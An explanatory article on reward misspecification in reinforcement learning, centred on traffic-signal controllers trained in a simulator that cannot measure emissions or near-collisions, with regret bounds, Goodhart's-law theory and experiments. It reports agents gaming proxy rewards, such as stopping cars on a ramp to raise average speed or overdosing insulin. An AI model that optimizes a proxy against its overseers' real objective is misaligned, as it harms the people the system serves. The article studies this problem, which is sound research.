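# Reward misspecification when the training simulator cannot measure part of the real objective

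## The simulator, the controller and the two objectives

A traffic signal controller can learn its timing in a computer simulation that reports queue lengths, then be deployed in a city that also cares about carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which the score that a learning system maximizes during training differs from the objective of the people who deploy it. The mismatch is especially hard to repair when the simulator cannot compute part of the real objective, because the designers cannot write that part into the training score even if they know exactly what is missing.

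At a single crossing of two roads, the controller scores better in training the shorter the queues are. Two ways of timing the lights can leave equal queues but differ in how many drivers have to brake hard and pull away again, which uses more fuel and brings cars close together. Training scores both timings equally, but the city prefers the gentler one once the controller is in use.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that isolates this situation. Its controllers learn in CityFlow, a fast traffic simulator with no emission model. A fuller simulator, SUMO, then stands in for the city. This allows exact measurement, but it also means that none of the results come from real streets.

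### How the controller learns

These controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the scores its actions receive. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using such controllers on real streets, describes the cycle for one intersection. At each step the controller receives the state, a numerical description of the intersection that most often includes the number of vehicles queueing in each lane. It then chooses an action. In most published systems, the action sets the next phase (a set of compatible movements that get a green light together) and how long that phase lasts. The traffic moves on, partly by chance, to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a single-number rating of that action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to improve the rewards.

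A complete run of traffic is an episode, which in Sim2Signal lasts one simulated hour. Over an episode the rewards add up to the return, and training aims at a high return rather than at a high reward in any one step. The difference matters because a green light that clears one junction now can jam the next one shortly afterwards, as Chen and colleagues point out. Many formulations also discount the future. In the notation of *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026), the goal is to maximize

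J(π) = E[ Σᵢ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

where E stands for the expected value, π is the policy, sᵢ and aᵢ are the state and the action at step i, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

The designers decide what the reward should measure, and in traffic they commonly choose measures of flow. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review of the field in which 30 per cent of works based the reward on queue lengths, 13 per cent on vehicle delays, 9 per cent on waiting times and 4 per cent on throughput.

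An objective with several concerns in it needs a way of adding them up. Al Rafi and colleagues write both the training reward and the city's objective as a weighted sum of costs:

R = −Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is a cost component, one measured quantity such as queue length, and wᵢ is its weight. The minus sign turns the costs into a score where higher is better. Each raw quantity is divided by its own fixed number before weighting, so the weights express only relative importance and don't also have to convert between units such as vehicles and kilograms.

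A simulator that can count only queues may give the same score to two hours that the city would score differently. In the benchmark's safety-minded setting, the city puts a weight of 0.5 on queues and 2.0 on near-collisions. Suppose the normalized costs in one hour are 0.4 for queues and 0.1 for near-collisions (invented numbers). The city's score is −(0.5 × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.1), or −0.4, while the simulator includes only the queue term and gives −0.2. If near-collisions tripled and queues stayed the same, the city's score would fall to −0.8, but the simulator's would still be −0.2.

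### Why training happens in a simulator

A controller that learns by trial and error needs many trials. Al Rafi and colleagues give each controller 200 one-hour episodes before any further training begins. On a real street, that would take more than eight days of round-the-clock traffic, and the controller's early mistakes would affect drivers. *BIFROST* (2026), a paper on transferring robot policies out of simulation, notes more generally that real-world data are expensive, slow or risky to collect. Simulation has a further advantage, which *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes for robots. Engineers can easily restart a simulation from a saved state, run thousands of copies side by side, and replay the same moment under different actions to find out what changes the outcome, none of which they can do with real traffic.

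According to Chen and colleagues, CityFlow runs about 20 times faster than SUMO because it greatly simplifies the traffic. A research team that needs hundreds of episodes for each of dozens of controllers has good reason to use it. But CityFlow cannot estimate how much carbon dioxide a policy causes, whereas SUMO can, so a team that chooses CityFlow for its speed is also choosing which outcomes its controllers will learn to improve.

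### Four ways for simulator and street to differ

The sim-to-real gap is the performance lost between simulator and deployment. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) divides this gap according to the parts of the learning cycle. Al Rafi and colleagues used the same division and tested each part separately.

An observation gap is a difference in what the controller observes. The simulator provides the exact state s, while detectors on a street provide some function of it, o = h(s), with noise, blind spots and failures. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors in which a quarter reported no data at all. An action gap is a difference in how the controller's actions are carried out. On a street, the controller selects a phase, but the signal hardware switches to it only after a countdown, or rejects it because the current green has not reached its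 legal minimum. A transition gap is a difference in the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) with which one traffic state follows another. For example, cars accelerate at up to 2.6 metres per second squared in the benchmark's nominal setting and up to 0.5 in its snow setting. A reward gap is a difference between the objectives, R_sim ≠ R_real.

With blind detectors, delayed signals or snow on the road, the city still wants what it wanted before, and an engineer can measure the damage by subtraction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap of a policy π as

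G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ is one evaluation metric, computed once in simulation and once in the real environment. Al Rafi and colleagues do the same with travel time, in the opposite order because travel time is a cost. At one Cologne intersection, before they had introduced any deliberate gap, the same policy gave an average trip of 42.1 seconds in CityFlow and 55.4 seconds in SUMO. The move cost 13.3 seconds.

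Subtraction fails when the objectives differ. If the city's objective includes carbon dioxide, ψ_s does not exist, because CityFlow has no way to compute it. Comparing a metric that both environments share, such as travel time, does not help, because a policy can produce the same travel times in both while its emissions are far above what the city would accept. Even if the simulator modeled emissions perfectly, a policy that learned the wrong objective would do about as badly on the right one in simulation as in the city, so the gap would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues list the reward among the four sources of G(π), but a mismatch confined to the objective can leave G(π) at zero however much harm it does.

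### Regret

Al Rafi and colleagues therefore compare two policies in the deployment environment, both scored on the city's objective:

regret(π) = R_oracle − R_π

R_π is the score of the policy being evaluated. R_oracle is the score of the reward oracle, a reference policy trained from scratch in SUMO on the city's objective, which the other policies were not trained on. If the oracle scores −0.3 and a queue-trained policy scores −0.4, the regret is 0.1. In direct transfer, where a policy moves from CityFlow to SUMO with no correction, the regret measures how much the policy loses on the city's objective because training did not include it.

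The accuracy of a regret figure depends on how good the oracle is. The benchmark's oracle is the best policy found in 200 episodes of training, and a better one may exist. A weak oracle makes every other policy look closer to ideal than it is, and a policy that beat the oracle would have negative regret. Training an oracle also requires letting a controller learn by trial and error in the deployment environment, with the full objective as its reward. Researchers can do this when the deployment environment is itself a SUMO simulation, but a traffic department generally cannot, since it used a simulator to avoid such experiments on real roads. A department with a real junction therefore has to look for other signs that its controller is optimizing the wrong objective.

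### Wrong weight, missing term, uncomputable term

Objectives can differ for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

In the simplest case, the simulator computes a component and the training reward already includes it, but with the wrong weight. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this misweighting and illustrates it with traffic: the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which matters for carbon emissions, and the training reward gives acceleration too little weight. One of the four Sim2Signal settings is also a case of misweighting. Its real objective weights queues, delay and waiting time at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and Al Rafi and colleagues include it as a sanity check because the training reward has the same components. Designers who learn the right weights can retrain in the same simulator.

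A component may also be absent from the training reward even though the simulator could compute it. The benchmark's example is fairness between the roads that meet at a junction, which depends on how many vehicles each approach has discharged. CityFlow can count those vehicles. The paper is inconsistent on this point. One passage lists fairness among the terms that a simulator-trained policy cannot observe, and another says that both simulators can compute it. The two statements are consistent only if "cannot observe" means that nobody put fairness into the training reward, an omission the designers can fix in CityFlow once they notice it.

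In this benchmark, only SUMO computes carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions. The rest of the discussion calls these cost components unmeasured, because they are part of the deployment objective but the training simulator does not compute them. Even a designer who knows that the city gives carbon dioxide a weight of 2.0 cannot add that term to the training reward, because there is no emissions value to multiply by the weight. The designer can still train on a computable quantity that tends to rise and fall with emissions, or use the few scores that come back from deployment.

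In most experiments on wrong rewards, the simulator can measure everything in the true objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* pairs nine faulty training rewards with true ones, trains an agent on the faulty reward and evaluates it on the true reward. The researchers could compute the true reward at any time, so they could in principle have trained each agent on it. Whether a term is unmeasured depends on both the objective and the simulator, not on the subject matter. That paper treats carbon emissions as a weighting problem, because acceleration represents them and the simulator reports acceleration. In Sim2Signal, the cost is the emissions themselves, which CityFlow does not report.

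Within the benchmark, the designers could train in SUMO, as the oracle does. For a real city, a fuller simulator like SUMO would leave fewer terms of the objective unmeasured, but still some, and it would run roughly twenty times slower. SUMO's traffic is free of collisions by construction (would-be crashes end as emergency stops), so Al Rafi and colleagues had to count near-collisions instead. Their study also leaves out pedestrians, whom traffic agencies take into account.

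### How the wider literature defines the gap

Papers on the sim-to-real problem disagree on whether it includes a difference in objectives. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* gives the standard formal account, which treats the simulator and the real world as two Markov decision processes (models of states, actions and rewards). The two share a reward function r and differ only in their dynamics, so this account cannot represent a second objective. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, traces the gap mainly to mismatches in sensor readings and in how the robot and its surroundings interact. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the gap much more broadly, as any difference between an artifact, behaviour or observation from a simulation and its real-world counterpart. Unmeasured terms fit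 awkwardly even under this definition, because a controller's real emissions have no counterpart in CityFlow.

Three other works do include the reward in a four-part division of the sim-to-real gap. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* attributes the reward gap to researchers designing rewards around the simulators they have instead of quantifying the real world, which leaves real cases uncovered. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to software agents built on large language models, which tend to optimize for correct answers and ignore the time and money each step takes. They also use "reward gap" for the effect of other mismatches on the reward, as when a delayed action changes the outcome. In that case only the result is worse and the objective is unchanged, so subtraction still works. Al Rafi and colleagues define the reward gap as a difference between the objectives, the sense that matters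 for unmeasured terms. Hua Wei of Arizona State University is an author of all three works, so their agreement on the four-part division is weaker support than agreement among three independent groups would be.

*Physical AI* divides the gap between simulation and reality differently, into a dynamics gap, an observation gap, a distribution gap for objects and tasks that training did not cover, and an "objective gap", which arises when success in simulation is not success in reality. In its example, a robot inserts a part and the simulator counts the insertion as successful once the part reaches the right depth, but in a real fixture the part would not hold. The monograph says this kind of gap is easier to miss than errors of dynamics or observation, which is plausible because every log entry records a success. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the related argument, which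 it does not show experimentally, that after transfer a robot may keep placing objects as accurately as before while exceeding the permitted force.

For the faulty insertion, *Physical AI* recommends redefining success and the reward by the physical outcome, such as a fully seated plug, and relabelling the data. This fixes the problem if the simulator can tell a seated plug from a loose one. But according to the monograph, a simulator that treats contact as slightly soft can let a part slide into place in tight-tolerance insertion where the real part would bind. A designer using such a simulator can write "fully seated" into the reward and still get the wrong answer, and so faces much the same problem as the traffic engineer who wants to count carbon dioxide in CityFlow.

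## How a missing cost term produces regret

Leaving near-collisions out of the training reward harms the city only if the trained policy causes more of them than the best policy would. A short derivation from this gives an upper bound on regret.

### An upper limit on regret

Write the real cost of a policy π as

K(π) = V(π) + aH(π)

where V is the weighted sum of the visible components, H is the unmeasured term and a is its weight. In the safety-minded setting of Sim2Signal, V is the weighted queue cost and H is the near-collision cost. K is the deployment score with its sign reversed, so lower is better, and regret here compares a policy with the truly best one instead of a trained oracle.

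Call the policy with the lowest visible cost π_V and the policy with the lowest real cost π*. The regret of π_V is

K(π_V) − K(π*) = [V(π_V) − V(π*)] + a[H(π_V) − H(π*)]

The first bracket is zero or negative, because no policy has a lower V than π_V. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger, which leaves

regret(π_V) ≤ a[H(π_V) − H(π*)]

If the queue-trained policy causes no more near-collisions than the best policy, its regret is zero regardless of the weight the city gives near-collisions. The best policy is usually unknown, but near-collisions cannot fall below zero, so a cruder upper bound on the regret is aH(π_V). A city that knows its weight a could calculate this bound by counting near-collisions under the deployed policy, without training an oracle.

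The derivation assumes that V is the same in the simulator as on the street and that training finds the policy with the lowest V. If the simulated V is off by at most δ for every policy, and training stops within ε of the lowest simulated value, the limit grows by 2δ + ε. In Sim2Signal, Al Rafi and colleagues still found differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds in average travel time between CityFlow and SUMO across their ten road networks after calibration, and 200 episodes of training may not reach the optimum. They also trained each controller on its customary reward rather than the visible part of the city's objective, so wrong weights on the visible components can add to the regret they measured.

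Suppose a junction has only three possible policies, with these invented costs and a weight of 2 on near-collisions:

| Policy | Visible cost V | Near-collisions H | Real cost V + 2H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Training in the simulator picks A, which has the lowest visible cost V. The best policy is B, so the regret is 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8. The upper limit on regret is 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.0. This is 0.2 higher than the actual regret because the derivation dropped A's advantage over B in visible cost.

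Whether the omission matters depends on the weight. When the weight is below 0.4, A is the best policy and the city loses nothing by ignoring near-collisions. Between 0.4 and 4 the best policy is B, and above 4 it is C. At a weight of 5, A's cost is 6.0 and C's is 3.5, so the regret has grown to 2.5 although the trained policy is the same.

### When reweighting can replace the measurement

CityFlow cannot count near-collisions, but it can count how often the lights change. Let S be the number of phase switches on a normalized scale, equal to 3 for policy A and 1 for both B and C. If the designers train on V + 0.2S, the objective is 1.6 for A, 1.4 for B and 2.2 for C, so training picks B. This reduces the regret to zero without measuring near-collisions.

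The designers didn't need to choose the weight of 0.2 carefully, since any weight above 0.1 puts B ahead of A. But this works only because B happens to be the policy the city prefers. If the city's weight on near-collisions were 5, the best policy would be C. B and C switch equally often and B has the lower V, so no weight on switches would put C ahead of B. The designers would still get B, with a regret of 0.2.

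Reweighting can replace H completely if H is itself a weighted sum of visible components for every policy the controller could follow:

H = c + Σᵢ bᵢφᵢ

Adding abᵢ to the weight of each visible component then reproduces the real cost, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any decision. Often, there only needs to be some choice of visible weights that gives the best policy the lowest cost, as there is for B in the example, even if the costs calculated with those weights are wrong for every policy.

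Reweighting fails when two policies have the same visible components but different values of H, like the two signal timings with equal queues and different amounts of hard braking. Every weighting of the visible components gives such policies the same score.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric picture of the general condition. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. For a system with finitely many states and actions, the achievable combinations of frequencies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Every reward is a linear function on this solid, so it defines a direction, and training looks for the corner farthest in that direction. Changing the weights on the visible components changes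 the direction, but only within the range those components span. If no direction in that range leads to the corner that is best for the city, no reweighting will make training find it.

The designers can't use CityFlow to check whether they are in the favourable case, because the check requires values of H. To know that phase switches are a good substitute for near-collisions, they need either evidence from deployment or some prior understanding of how drivers behave at a changing light.

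### Moving together, unrelated, or trading off

The damage from a missing term depends on how H changes as training lowers V. If H changes on average by b for each unit change in V, lowering V by one unit lowers the real cost by 1 + ab.

When b is positive, the two costs rise and fall together. Queued vehicles burn fuel, so a controller trained only to shorten queues may well reduce carbon dioxide emissions too, a benefit the simulator doesn't measure. Some regret can remain if another policy would cut emissions much further while making queues only slightly longer.

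When b is zero, the unmeasured term H is unrelated to the visible cost V, so each reduction in V improves the real objective by the same amount and leaves H unchanged. Regret arises because, among the many policies with nearly equal queues, some have far lower emissions, and training does not select for them.

When b is negative, the controller shortens queues but causes more near-collisions. This raises the real cost only if b is below −1/a. With a weight of 2, that means H must rise by more than half a unit for each unit V falls. Moving from policy C to policy B cuts V by 0.8 and raises H by 0.2, or a quarter of a unit per unit of V, so the real cost falls. Moving from B to A cuts V by only 0.2 and raises H by 0.5, or two and a half units per unit of V, so the real cost rises.

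The same problem appears in statistical work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. This work models the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing M very high depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often ξ takes extreme values. Heavy tails favour either a weak form of the law, in which further optimization does not help the goal, or a strong form, in which it harms the goal. According to the summary of these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy.

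Here the measure is −V and the goal is −(V + aH), so the discrepancy is the missing term, aH. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points out that the earlier results assume the goal and the discrepancy are independent. A missing cost normally violates this assumption, because a high H both lowers the goal and raises the discrepancy. The 2025 paper drops the assumption and still finds the strong form when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normally distributed, which the paper classes as benign, the average relation between measure and goal is a straight line, so training that helps at first keeps helping.

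### Why more optimization can enlarge the loss

If training on V passes through policies C, B and A in that order, the visible cost falls from 2.0 to 1.2 to 1.0. The real cost falls from 2.6 to 2.2, then rises to 3.0. An engineer watching the training curve sees steady progress, even though the step from B to A harms the city.

A poor controller usually has faults that are bad for everyone, such as giving green to an empty road, and fixing them lowers V without raising H. Once they are fixed, the easiest way to reduce V further is to raise H, because H carries no weight in training.

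In the geometric picture of Karwowski and colleagues, training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the training reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward must rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it turns and slides along the face in the allowed direction closest to the training reward, which may lower the true reward. Each further face brings another turn and another chance of a decline. The risk increases as training goes on, because with each turn the angle between the path and the training reward grows and the gains in the training reward shrink.

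They also measured how often this happens. In small artificial environments (grids, a cliff edge, trees and randomly generated systems), they drew a true reward at random, blended it with a second random reward in varying proportions, and trained on the blends with increasing intensity. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often a missing term will cause trouble in traffic, because blending in a random reward is different from omitting a term. It also excludes policies whose true reward rises steadily but ends well below the best available.

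Regret depends on where the reward is wrong as well as how wrong it is. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of language-model training, finds that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward outputs. If the training reward misjudges only poor outputs, a strongly optimized model soon stops producing them. Likewise, among the three policies, ranking A above B causes the regret because these two have the lowest visible cost. A similar mistake between two policies with enormous queues would have had no effect.

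### The theorem on incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits part of the real objective eventually pushes utility below any given level.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes. A person's utility U is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. An artificial agent receives a different objective, which includes only J of the attributes, with J < L, and rises strictly with each of those. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises strictly with every attribute. Giving up some of one attribute therefore always frees resources for another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The agent eventually brings its objective to the highest feasible value, or raises it without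 limit if there is no highest value.

They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes, so the process would not have settled.

That alone may not matter much to the person. The second theorem adds a condition on the utility function and the resource limit together. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. By this theorem, the condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every incomplete objective of this kind and every omitted attribute, utility ends at or below u whenever the attribute's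 lower bound is low enough. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Given some further technical requirements, it is enough that the value of a little more of any attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even division gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. A system that optimizes only the sum of revenue and engagement sets each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to their minimum of zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

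We can test the assumptions on a traffic signal controller by reversing the signs of its costs, so that shorter queues and fewer near-collisions count as increases in the attributes. Two assumptions hold easily, since a weighted sum with positive weights rises strictly with each attribute and a reward based on queues leaves out near-collisions.

The assumption about resources is doubtful because it requires that tolerating more near-collisions always makes shorter queues possible. Tolerating more might sometimes shorten queues, for example if rapid phase changes clear a short queue faster but also surprise drivers. But a junction can discharge only so many vehicles per minute, and once the queues are as short as the road layout allows, more near-collisions cannot shorten them. The policy with the shortest queues need not cause the most near-collisions possible, so the first theorem's conclusion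 does not follow here.

The lower bound is not very low either. Only a finite number of vehicles can pass through a junction in an hour, and they can have only finitely many near-collisions, so the real cost has a maximum. That maximum may be more than any city would accept, but it is not "worse than any level one cares to name". Also, 200 episodes of training can't guarantee complete optimization. The theorem therefore explains why optimization tends to worsen whatever the reward omits, but it can't predict how much a given controller will lose. The regret limit, with measured values of H, is more informative for that. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers had similar doubts about how far the results apply to real settings.

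In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to the theorem on its own terms. The first concerns the lower bounds on the attributes. In his example, the attributes are happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, but the agent maximizes only x, which brings x to about 4.25 and y to 0. If both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even though beauty disappears. If both start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish harm from benefit. The second objection is that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although optimizing a partial objective can clearly do damage under such functions too.

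Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this condition holds and the first theorem applies, complete optimization must leave things worse than they were at the start. A junction plausibly satisfies Actual Balance, because a city would probably keep its old signals rather than accept the greatest possible number of near-collisions. But the argument still relies on the first theorem, and so on its doubtful assumption about resources.

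His distinction between two kinds of loss helps interpret regret figures. Ideal proxy loss, like regret, compares the outcome with the best one available, while actual proxy loss compares it with the situation before any optimization. If the city's existing signals behave like policy C, with a real cost of 2.6, then installing policy A gives an ideal loss of 0.8 and an actual loss of 0.4. If the existing signals have a real cost of 3.5, policy A's regret is still 0.8 but the city gains 0.5, so a controller with positive regret may be well worth installing.

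### Nine faulty rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, reports the most detailed early experiments on these questions. They trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts the faults into three types: misweighting, ontological and scope. In an ontological fault, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed for congestion. In a scope fault, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city might monitor speeds only on highways and push the congestion onto local streets. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable,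 and in four of those five it fell abruptly.

| Environment | Fault in the training reward | Type | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
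| COVID | Penalty on health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari | Penalty on shooting included | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

The traffic agents drive cars and do not control signals. Each agent observes the position and speed of its own cars and of the vehicles directly in front of and behind them, and chooses how hard its cars accelerate. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving. In one road network, cars join a highway from a ramp, and in another the highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration.

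When average speed replaced commute time as the reward, small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the merging car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the people stuck on the ramp made the average commute much longer. Measuring speed only near the merge, and penalizing lane changes too lightly, also led to abrupt falls in the true reward.

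The underweighted acceleration penalty did no such harm, even in larger networks. The algebra suggests why a wrong weight is often milder than a missing term. If training gives H a weight a′ smaller than the true weight a, the same derivation shows that the regret is at most (a − a′) times the difference in H. The partial weight also steers training away from the policies with the highest H. In the three-policy example, a training weight of 0.5 on near-collisions, a quarter of the true weight, is enough to select B and remove the regret. In the table, only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with three of the four ontological ones, but nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a rate. The count also depends on how researchers strengthen the agent. The table lists the Atari agent with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, but its true reward eventually fell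 when the researchers trained it for longer.

The COVID agent comes closest to a controller with an unmeasured term. It adjusts the severity of social distancing rules, and its true objective has economic, health and political costs. One faulty reward omits the political cost. Larger networks trained on this reward imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy did very well on the two costs in the training reward, but the political cost rose because the agent imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of infection. Here, H increased as the agent became better at reducing V.

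The insulin agent was trained on a measure of medical risk, while the true objective was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. In that objective, an emergency visit costs 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin costs 0.32 dollars, so extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk further, but used so much insulin that their treatment cost more overall.

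The three-policy example can produce a similar abrupt fall. Suppose a small network cannot represent policy A. Trained on V, it settles on B, and the real cost is 2.2. A slightly larger network that can represent A switches to it, and the real cost jumps to 3.0. This jump cannot be predicted from the smaller networks' results, so the researchers also proposed detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one.

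A high correlation between training reward and true reward offered little protection. The researchers measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once at the point of highest training reward. It was lower for the trained policy but usually still strongly positive, even in cases where the true reward had fallen. Only the case of the stopped merging cars showed a negative correlation. Even if queues and near-collisions rise and fall together under today's traffic signals, a controller trained hard to reduce queues may not reduce both.

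Later theory gives further reasons not to judge a faulty reward by the size of its error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which reaching a goal earns a reward of M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn anything again. An intermediate state on the way to the goal has no value in itself. If the training reward gives this state just M/20, the best policy for the training reward is to stay there forever, collecting M/20 at every step, and never reach the goal. Similarly, high speed on a highway is a means to a short commute, and an agent rewarded for speed found a way to maximize it that left some drivers stationary.

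The regret limit assumes exact optimization, so it leaves out how the error in the reward interacts with the learning algorithm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by many small adjustments. It shows that this training can stall around mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time, that a reward which ranks every policy correctly can still slow learning, and that some reward errors help. A policy trained briefly on the city's full objective may therefore not beat one trained briefly on queues, even though it would if both were trained to the optimum.

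## How emissions, near-collisions and fairness are measured

The derivation of the regret limit treated the unmeasured term H as a number available after deployment. In Sim2Signal, that number comes from SUMO, which calculates carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions from the movements of simulated cars. Each calculation uses its own data and assumptions, and these can affect which signal timing ranks best.

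### Carbon dioxide

SUMO's default emission figures are based on the Handbook Emission Factors for Road Transport (HBEFA), a European database of what different vehicles emit. HBEFA is an inventory that gives total emissions for a given mix of vehicles, distance driven and general state of traffic. This is enough to estimate a region's emissions, but two signal timings at one junction may differ mainly in how often cars stop and pull away, and HBEFA does not take acceleration as an input.

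Krajzewicz, Behrisch and colleagues, in *Second Generation of Pollutant Emission Models for SUMO*, describe how they turned the inventory into a model that gives a value for every simulated second. For each class of vehicle and each pollutant, they fitted the formula

e = c₀ + c₁va + c₂va² + c₃v + c₄v² + c₅v³

where e is the rate of emission, v is the car's speed, a is its acceleration and the six c's are fitted coefficients. The formula simplifies an expression for the power an engine must produce to overcome the resistance to driving.

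HBEFA records how emissions change with the slope of the road but not with acceleration, so the developers used slope to estimate the effect of acceleration. Krajzewicz (2023) explained in *HBEFA Emission Model*, a thread on SUMO's mailing list, that climbing and accelerating demand the same kind of power from an engine. The slopes in the database correspond to accelerations of at most 0.6 metres per second squared, and the developers extrapolated beyond that. Cars in Sim2Signal's nominal setting accelerate from a stop at up to 2.6 metres per second squared. The emissions of a car leaving the stop line can therefore lie well outside the range of the data, and these emissions matter a great deal when comparing signal timings.

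The code in Eclipse SUMO's *HelpersHBEFA3.h* sets emissions to zero when a car slows down more sharply than it would by coasting, or when the formula gives a negative result. Al Rafi and colleagues read these values lane by lane and add them up over the hour to get a total in kilograms.

The coefficients depend on the vehicle class. SUMO's documentation gives the default as a petrol car that meets the Euro 4 emission standard. Al Rafi and colleagues define their metric by the HBEFA-based model but name no vehicle class, so it is a reasonable guess that they used the default. The table applies the coefficients in Eclipse SUMO's *HelpersHBEFA3.cpp* to the default car and to a Euro 6 diesel. In the third row, a car brakes from the benchmark's top speed of 13.39 metres per second at 4.5 metres per second squared, then immediately accelerates back at 2.6 metres per second squared. The figure in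 that row is the increase over driving the same distance at constant speed.

| Carbon dioxide | Euro 4 petrol car | Euro 6 diesel car |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with the engine running | 2.62 g/s | 1.10 g/s |
| Steady 50 km/h | 2.34 g/s | 1.83 g/s |
| One stop and restart, without waiting | 25.5 g | 16.5 g |
| Idling time that emits as much as one stop | 10 s | 15 s |

The petrol car emits more per second standing still than at 50 kilometres an hour. This is hard to believe, because a moving car's engine also has to overcome air and rolling resistance. The fit may be poor at low speeds. Krajzewicz and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the model, some classes lacked data for low speeds and the curves were wrong at a standstill.

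The choice of class can also reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose one signal timing adds a stop for each driver but saves 12 seconds of waiting compared with another. It lowers emissions for the petrol car, because the saved idling outweighs the extra stop, but raises them for the diesel car. The comparison can also depend on how SUMO treats idling. SUMO keeps engines running at red lights unless the user turns on automatic stop-start, and with stop-start the later part of a long wait would emit nothing.

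At any steady speed up to 50 kilometres an hour, the default petrol car emits between 2.1 and 2.6 grams per second. Much of its modelled total therefore depends on how long cars spend on the road, which CityFlow reports. The number of stops also matters, but how hard drivers accelerate hardly does, because the coefficient c₂ is zero for carbon dioxide in every class. The term c₁va adds up to the same amount over a given change of speed whether the driver makes it quickly or slowly. A signal timing that led to gentler starts, without reducing the number of stops, would get no credit for them.

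Hills have almost no effect on simulated fuel use either. In the mailing-list thread, a SUMO user reported that a diesel vehicle consumed 22.3 grams of fuel on a network with elevation and 22.5 grams on one without. This is because the developers used the slope data to represent acceleration and left no separate term for gradient in the formula.

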